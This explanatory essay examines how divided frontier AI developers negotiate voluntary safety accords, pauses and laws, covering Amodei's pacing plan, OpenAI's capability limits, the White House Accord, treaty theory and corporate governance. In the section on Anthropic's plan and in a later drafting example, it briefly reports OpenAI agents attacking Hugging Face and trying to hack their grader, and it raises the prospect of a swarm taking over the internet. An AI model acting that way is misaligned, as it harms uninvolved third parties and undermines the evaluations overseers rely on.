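# How divided AI developers adopt a contested safety agreement or pause, and what makes it hold

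## What is being agreed, and how AI developers are divided

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also build large models. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies publicly called for development to slow so that safety work could keep up. Since then leading developers have signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back some of their own work, but the companies have not agreed to a joint pause. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that the eleven weeks from the first September call to early December had brought no new law or real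 enforcement.

### Promises, pauses and ratification

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. A company can make one alone, or several can make one together in a shared text. An agreement is contested if some of those asked to accept it oppose all or part of it.

A pause, or moratorium, stops a named activity, such as training or releasing a class of models, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set off the current debate with his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same distinction a few days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The distinction is less sharp in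 practice. Supporters of a rule that forbids training above some capability level until safeguards exist call it pacing, but it works as a conditional pause for the first company to reach that level.

Signing a treaty, ratifying it and complying with it are separate acts, and a state may do some without the others. A state's signature usually records that its negotiators accept the wording. Ratification comes later, when the state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. Compliance means doing what the treaty requires. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the Senate rejected it in 1999, yet the country carried out no nuclear test explosion in the two decades after signing. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, let its emissions run well above its target, and announced its withdrawal in 2011.

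Companies have no settled equivalent of ratification. The closest is for a company's authorised body, normally its board, to accept a negotiated text as binding on the company, by contract or by public pledge. Much of what was treated as agreement in September had not even been signed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the endorsements of Amodei's essay on 12 September. Musk's came after an hour, Altman's after two and a half, and that of Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, after nine. All three were social media posts, and the core of Musk's was "Dario is right".

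Legitimacy has a factual and a normative sense. An agreement is legitimate in the factual sense if the people it affects accept it as rightfully binding, which surveys or patterns of obedience can show. It is legitimate in the normative sense if it deserves that acceptance, which has to be argued from who had a voice and whether the terms are fair. An agreement can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in September that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Associated Press). His objection is normative, so it would still apply if every leading developer signed and most of the public were content.

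### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

Calls for a joint pause predate the present debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No joint pause followed. Musk, who signed the letter, also founded xAI that year.

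Amodei now writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them for alignment (the work of making a model's actions match human intentions) seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models do show the failures researchers need to study, so an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

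This is a reasonable account of why alignment research would have gained little from a pause in 2023. It is a weaker case against the letter, which called for developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditing. Developers are still arguing over such protocols in late 2026. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and that benefit did not depend on how capable the models were.

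Two months after the letter, OpenAI floated something close to pacing. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects might collectively agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would back the limit, with power to audit systems and restrict their deployment.

### Anthropic: three steps, then five principles for a law

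Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which may do the same in turn. He says this caused a sharp acceleration starting in about the summer of 2026. The other is an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei says he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines.

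His September plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, including, in Huamani's account, offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and OpenAI followed. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei ranks possible deals with such governments by feasibility, according to an AP report carried by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release is harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement is harder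 still.

On 30 November he turned from steps to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for a law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out what each would require of frontier companies (smaller ones would be exempt):

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
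- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, on a pattern close to bank supervision.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
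- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. He would leave the thresholds to an agency such as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and proposes no values himself.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these. If each model may help build its successor only after a wait of *w* days, there can be at most 365/*w* generations in a year, even if building a model took no time. A 90-day wait allows about four generations, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A wait that short would hardly constrain a company that produces a new frontier model every few months. Amodei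 argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Anthropic began moving towards legal compulsion before either essay appeared. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said transparency laws were not enough by themselves and asked governments to play a larger part. By November, Amodei was blunter, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed.

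Amodei still rejects a full stop. He writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build AI safely ("if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop"). He no longer lists his 2023 objection that the time would be wasted. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it covered every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. If rivals are the main obstacle, Anthropic could agree to a pause that binds it only when the others join, but no promise by others would be enough if Amodei would still object because of AI's benefits or his belief that it can be built safely.

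### OpenAI: limits relative to people

OpenAI had already asked in September for mandatory national safety requirements. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would back international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a company post that also ruled out fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Altman differed from Amodei mainly on what had to come first. He welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and he named international coordination as the clearest case where OpenAI would need government.

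Unlike Anthropic's waiting period, the proposal of 30 November would limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. This requirement is close to Amodei's fifth principle. The limit on relative capability has no counterpart among his five, since it would hold back even a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

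The company favours perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* word-pieces that come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is continuous, which suits a shared scale. Two companies can compare scores only if they use the same test text and correct for different ways of splitting it into pieces, and a model trained on the test text will score too well. Perplexity alone also does not show how a model compares with a person, which is what the proposed limit is about.

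The new proposal contains almost nothing on enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that it does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. It does state that the test for passing the first threshold should centre on whether people can still monitor what models do. In 2023 OpenAI had at least outlined an inspection body. Altman called the new proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

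### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Hassabis has endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan but reserved judgement on its details. Earlier in 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government oversight. He wrote that industry would probably have to fund the body so that it could attract technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. On 30 November he also backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on human control of AI.

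Microsoft's leaders, Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, favour slowing down on certain conditions. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but demanded broad representation across countries and academia. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". He also disputes part of Anthropic's approach to safety because he thinks treating Claude as if it were a person makes the risks worse.

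Musk backs a slowdown but doubts that someone in government without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is fit for release. He said in the summer that competitors could judge this if they had a week or two with each new model, because they have an incentive to keep one another honest.

Meta is the clearest dissenter among the large American developers. Mark Zuckerberg does not claim that AI is harmless, but he sees no need for a coordinated slowdown. He argues that every company has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training, and that legal liability already encourages it to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers train on, goes further, saying "we don't need any new laws", and would leave the pace to the market.

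### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments to law, relying mainly on the September accord. AP reporters listed the president's pushback and the White House's reluctance to lose the American edge over China among the obstacles to coordinated pacing. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for government. In November he dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as a bid for rules that only the largest companies can afford. Sacks is an adviser, and his posts are not administration policy.

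Congress may legislate separately from the companies. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, which goes further than any of these companies has.

There is little evidence on China. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having the same change of heart, but he cited no Chinese official or developer, so his remark suggests at most that nobody there was publicly calling to slow down. That month the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei applauded. He also supports three bills that would tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as AI chips, and Beijing might understandably object to negotiating a joint limit on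 the speed of AI development under such restrictions.

### Four disagreements that run together

These people disagree about at least four things: how large the risk is, whether slowing down would reduce it, who should enforce a limit, and whether rivals would comply with one. Public argument tends to hide these differences by sorting people into those for and those against slowing down.

| Developer | Size of the risk | Would slowing help? | Who should enforce? | Would rivals follow? |
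|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic damage possible within about a year | Yes, if the time goes into alignment | Regulators able to block training | Not all of them without a law; China's progress limits how far to slow |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, and too much power in few hands | Yes, with safeguards shown at each threshold | Companies first, then national law; no enforcer named in November | It does not know what standards rivals keep |
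| Google DeepMind | Serious enough for a global pact | Yes, details open | An industry-funded standards body, working with governments | No clear statement |
| Microsoft | Serious; Suleyman also faults human-like AI | Yes, if deliberate | Regulation with broad representation | No clear statement |
| xAI | Long-standing alarm | Yes | Competitors reviewing one another's models | Mutual review would keep them honest |
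| Meta | Manageable by each company | Not if coordinated | Each company, under existing liability | Beside the point if each sets its own pace |

The companies disagree less about the size of the risk than their quarrels suggest, but they fear different things. Altman names two catastrophes, loss of control to AI and the concentration of extraordinary power in too few hands. Someone who worries about concentrated power has reason to be wary of a pact among four or five companies, even one that reduces the risk of losing control. Opinions also differ within the companies. VandeHei and Allen relay Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

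Whether slowing helps depends on what developers do with the time and on how fast models would otherwise improve. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and now assesses Anthropic from outside, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If that is right, an early delay now postpones more improvement than the same delay would have a few years ago. The finding doesn't show whether the extra weeks produce better safeguards. Zuckerberg and Huang could accept all of this, because they claim that each company already has enough reason to take the time it needs.

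Even developers who otherwise agree are divided over enforcement. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed pacing on the same day, but they differ on who should judge: a regulator, the companies in the first instance, an industry-funded body or competitors. An agreement that did not name an enforcer could attract all four, but it would postpone settling that disagreement.

Developers doubt rivals both at home and in China. Amodei notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits alone can lose its place quickly. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether others keep comparable standards. A shared rule with some means of checking compliance would answer that worry. On China, Amodei thinks democracies can slow by no more than the American lead, or Chinese projects that do not slow will overtake them.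 thezvi accepts the logic but thinks the lead is larger and the danger more manageable. In September, Sacks highlighted the argument that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up. How much delay American companies could accept if China does not join depends on how long the lead is and how quickly it would shrink, which are empirical questions.

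## Writing a text that divided developers will sign

Drafters can win signatures from divided developers by leaving things out of the text, such as who will enforce it, but any of these omissions can make a signature mean less. The main AI example so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text that six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

### Choices in the draft

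Drafters first have to choose whether to cover training, public release, use inside the company, or a particular ability such as breaking into computer systems. A rule about public release alone would not cover harm that occurs earlier. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

An agreement's definitions set the limits of what it covers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft requires the parties to presume that any developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,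 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets its limit on training as a number of computing operations, which an inspector can apply without judging anyone's intentions. Each company can also see from the number exactly what it would give up, which makes signing harder, but neither draft needed a developer's signature.

Lawyers call a precise duty a rule and an open-ended one a standard. "Wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one" is a rule, and anyone with the company's records can check whether the company followed it. "Maintain robust controls" is a standard. Standards stay useful longer in a field where methods change every few months, and companies can sign one without agreeing on what it means. This postpones their disagreement until somebody has to decide whether a control was robust.

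Whoever writes the first draft sets the terms that others must argue to change. A government can write it, but may leave some companies out of the process. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. A company probably knows better than officials what its rivals would accept, but it has an incentive to leave out of its draft anything it opposes.

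A drafter can also start from published plans. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each released one in the summer. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed on Washington's role. A drafter who wanted all three to sign could include independent testing and leave out Washington's role.

Drafters also choose whether companies must sign the whole text or can sign parts of it. A single package lets companies trade concessions. For example, one may accept outside testing it dislikes in return for security rules it wants its rivals to follow. But one disputed clause can stop a company from signing at all. If the parts are separable, a company can accept some and refuse others, as xAI did with the European Union's Code of Practice, but every company may then choose only the parts that demand the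 least of it. A compulsory core with optional additions limits that problem.

A text can leave some disputes to be settled later. Amodei's legislative plan, for instance, leaves an agency to set the values of its capability thresholds. Deferring a dispute works better if the text names who will decide and by when, and sets a rule for the meantime. Without an interim rule, a company that expects to dislike the decision gains by delaying it.

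### Breadth against depth

The breadth of an agreement is how many of the relevant parties it covers. Its depth is how far it makes them depart from what they would have done without it, a definition from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Other scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states usually keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters less than clear texts and practical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little change in their behavior, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties were shallow.

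Let *g*(*d*) be what a party gains by breaking an agreement of depth *d*, *p* the chance that others notice, and *L* the loss they can then inflict. The party complies as long as *g*(*d*) ≤ *pL*. Since *g* grows with *d*, a deeper agreement needs better detection or heavier penalties. With weak detection and light penalties, an agreement will hold only if it is shallow or if the parties want to do what it requires anyway.

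Depth also tends to fall as drafters add signatories. Suppose five developers would accept waiting periods of the kind Amodei proposes, but of different lengths: 90, 60, 30, 14 and 0 days (these numbers are invented). A uniform wait can be no longer than the least willing signatory accepts:

| Signatories | Longest uniform wait | Total delay across signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 days | 0 days |
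| The four most willing | 14 days | 56 days |
| The three most willing | 30 days | 90 days |
| The two most willing | 60 days | 120 days |
| The most willing alone | 90 days | 90 days |

Total delay is greatest with only two signatories, but it is a poor measure of safety if the other three companies overtake them. A drafter who worries about the fastest company may therefore reasonably prefer four signatories and 14 days.

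Michael Gilligan (2004) argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off weakens when signatories can make different commitments. If each of the five developers committed to the longest wait it would accept, all could sign and their waits would total 194 days. But a company willing to wait 90 days if its rivals do the same may refuse if one of them waits only 14.

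European treaties on acid rain illustrate both points. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required every party to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. All of them did, but several had already planned such cuts, and Britain, a large emitter, stayed out. The 1994 Oslo Protocol gave each country its own target, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb. Britain signed it and accepted an 80 per cent cut by 2010. Its power stations were moving from coal to gas at the time, so this target was also less demanding than it looks.

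Defenders of shallow agreements answer Downs, Rocke and Barsoom by arguing that a weak first text can lead to stronger ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required governments to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. The early meetings gave governments a place to share evidence and a text to amend. But scientists also reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and manufacturers were developing substitutes, so the convention does not fully explain the later cuts.

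In a 1998 follow-up, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group can end up cooperating more deeply if it starts with the most willing states and admits others later than if it admits everyone at the start, because latecomers have to accept terms already in place. For AI developers, this favours a strict pact between two or three companies over a mild one among all of them, provided the first members can survive the competition while they wait for the rest.

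### The White House Accord

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico, both from unnamed sources, that the idea for the accord came from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with President Trump, and circulated a draft before the meeting. Huang gathered support, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

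The meeting was a lunch at the White House on 29 September. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, put it at nearly two hours, with nearly two dozen executives attending. The text has the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of it. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four "layers of controls and audits" follow:

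1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing from outside.
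4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal and external reviewers, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They went no further on law than saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord's opening principle is close to Zuckerberg's argument against a coordinated slowdown, and the reported text sets no limit on speed. Instead of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, the accord has an outside auditor whose level of access isn't stated. Meta probably wouldn't have signed a text closer to Amodei's plan, and Nvidia might not have either. Amodei wanted much more, but rivals who had resisted coordination did at least publicly promise an outside check and a board committee.

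Six executives signed alongside Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign.

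A company that did not sign is not necessarily opposed. Nadella, for example, had backed pacing that same month. A company may not have been asked to sign, its board may not have approved the text yet, or it may object to a single clause. Signatories and guests also do not divide by type of business, since Nvidia and AMD both sell chips and only Nvidia signed.

### What the signatories left open

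The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but the published wording does not define that term and gives no test for what counts as "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The accord also has no penalties or timeline, as Stan reported.

The phrase "as intended" may matter more than any of these gaps. The second and third layers check whether a company's controls operate as intended, and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a weak monitoring system that worked exactly as designed. Financial auditors distinguish between testing whether a control operates and testing whether its design is good enough. The published wording covers the first test more clearly than the second.

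The document is also unclear about how firmly it commits companies. Eastland points out that it says companies "should" implement the four layers, which reads as advice. Near the end, however, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Together, the passages amount to a recommendation to the industry and a promise by the six. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

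Some of the vagueness may have been useful. According to Eastland, Trump administration officials had been wary of the groups best placed to evaluate frontier models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Naming one of those groups as auditor could have kept the president from signing. The wording "an independent external auditor or evaluator" leaves each company free to hire one of them.

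The accord requires more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the third layer added little for them, and OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024. The same clauses could require a company with no such plans to hire staff, give outsiders new access and send new reports to its directors.

### From signature to dates

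On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. A definition could eventually help settle what the accord covers, but the accord's clauses use the term "frontier models", so the government would still have to link the two terms. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't say how it would work.

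The more important step came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met all six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
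- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

The text had no dates before, so adding them supports the view that shallow agreements can deepen, but the additions are modest. The December deadline for controls is only for announcing a process, so a company could meet it with no new control in operation. Auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Those standards are "internal", which leaves open whether all six companies will have the same ones. The board review is the only part of the timetable that deals directly with compliance, and it is worded the least firmly.

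### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The accord was the third prominent set of voluntary promises in a little over three years. In July 2023 seven companies accepted eight commitments at President Biden's White House, and another eight companies joined that September. In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea, which made the Seoul text the most international of the three.

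| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 16 companies, including all seven from 2023 and xAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Models covered | Mainly generative models more powerful than any then released | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models", undefined |
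| Main safety promise | Test models before release, with outside experts taking part | Assess severe risks and set thresholds for intolerable ones | Monitor models during training and deployment |
| Oversight | Public reports on capabilities and limits | A published safety framework; internal accountability | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| Dates | To begin at once and last until similar rules become law | Framework due by the February 2025 summit in France | None at signing; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
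| Duty to stop work | None stated | Yes, if a company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | None stated |
| Outside judge of compliance | None | None | None; each company hires its own auditor |

The 2023 commitments look shallow by the 1996 definition. The National Law Review reported that industry leaders said at the time that the commitments matched what the seven companies were already doing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

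Voluntary texts can lead to binding law, though a change of government can undo it. In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty.

The Seoul text had the most first signatories, even though it was the only one with a duty to stop. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds in its safety framework. This is a conditional pause on paper, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, much as in Gilligan's argument, and a company could sign without knowing whether its threshold would ever be inconvenient. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks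 before the summit, so the promise required more change from companies that had none.

The 2026 accord is weaker than Seoul on the duty to stop. Its layers of oversight are more detailed than Seoul's clause on accountability, and nothing in the published wording cancels the earlier promise, which five of the accord's six signatories had made at the start. Drafters have added ways to check controls but left each company to decide when a risk is serious enough to stop work.

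### Signs that vagueness won the signatures

Undefined verbs are the easiest sign to spot. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's system during training, and the accord requires the developer to ensure that any issue is "remediated". One signatory could take this to mean stopping the run until it understands the failure, while another could block the route the agent used and resume training the same afternoon. If choosing between those readings would have lost the drafters a signatory, the text got signed because the verb was vague.

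Missing dates are weaker evidence, since companies may need time to work out what they can do. Their response to a proposed date is more revealing. All six signatories accepted dates within ten weeks, so the lack of a timetable was probably not what had made the accord acceptable to them. A date for a shared threshold or a common testing method would test their agreement more than a date for hiring an auditor.

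The third sign is that nobody outside the signatories is assigned to decide whether they complied. A text can have this fault even if it names reviewers. Under the December timetable, each company's board committee reviews that company's own compliance, and the accord assigns no one to compare the six reviews. Two committees could look at similar controls and disagree about whether they were robust, and nobody would be responsible for deciding which committee had read the text correctly.

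## Getting a mandate inside each company

A chief executive can sign a safety agreement, but other people in the company can later refuse to carry it out, bring in new directors or leave. An internal mandate is the authority a company's negotiator has from its board, owners and staff to accept given terms. Directors and some shareholders have legal powers to grant or withdraw this authority. Staff and outside investors often have no such powers, but a developer that lost their support might be unable to keep the agreement.

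### Who can commit a company and who can reverse it

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who appoint and oversee the chief executive. The chief executive can usually issue a public pledge alone, but a decision to stop the company's main line of research for months would normally go to the board. The board can also reverse that decision, and if it won't, stockholders can replace the directors with people who will.

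Anthropic has divided these powers among several groups. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Public investors hold Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the other 50.1% belongs to a single share, which the seven co-founders vote through a company called Founder LLC. Each co-founder has one vote there, so any four can decide how the share is voted. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to be independent experts with no financial stake. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

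To accept a joint pause, Amodei would therefore need the support of a board on which the Trust fills most of the seats. Public shareholders could complain but not outvote the founders. There is also a check on the trustees, though who holds it seems to have changed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders act against the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. According to thezvi's reading of the listing prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together. Employees get shares that vote only on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives Anthropic's staff a small formal role in governing the company.

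OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. A veto is better suited to blocking a release than to accepting a pact with rivals. The committee might be able to stop OpenAI from leaving a pause early, if leaving counted as a safety decision. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that the Foundation is a separate check, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. He also thinks that if the structure hurt a stock market listing, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who approved it to loosen it.

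Getting a mandate is simpler at Meta because Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of all votes. His decision to join a pause, or later to leave it, would nearly settle the matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Other shareholders could propose a pause at an annual meeting, but they would have no better chance of winning the vote than those activists had.

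### What directors may do when a pause costs money

Directors have broad legal freedom to accept a costly pause. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Directors of an ordinary company must still ultimately aim to create value for stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court rejected an anti-takeover plan that Craigslist's directors had defended as a way to keep the site from being run to maximize profit. But a board could justify a pause as a way to avoid lawsuits, theft of a model or harsher regulation, all of which could reduce the company's long-term value. Directors also face some legal risk if they do nothing. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a suit proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, who allegedly had no system for monitoring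 food safety.

A public benefit corporation gives directors more discretion. They must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated public purpose. A balancing decision meets their duties if they are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Directors may therefore choose a costly pause. Only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the public cannot use it to force a pause.

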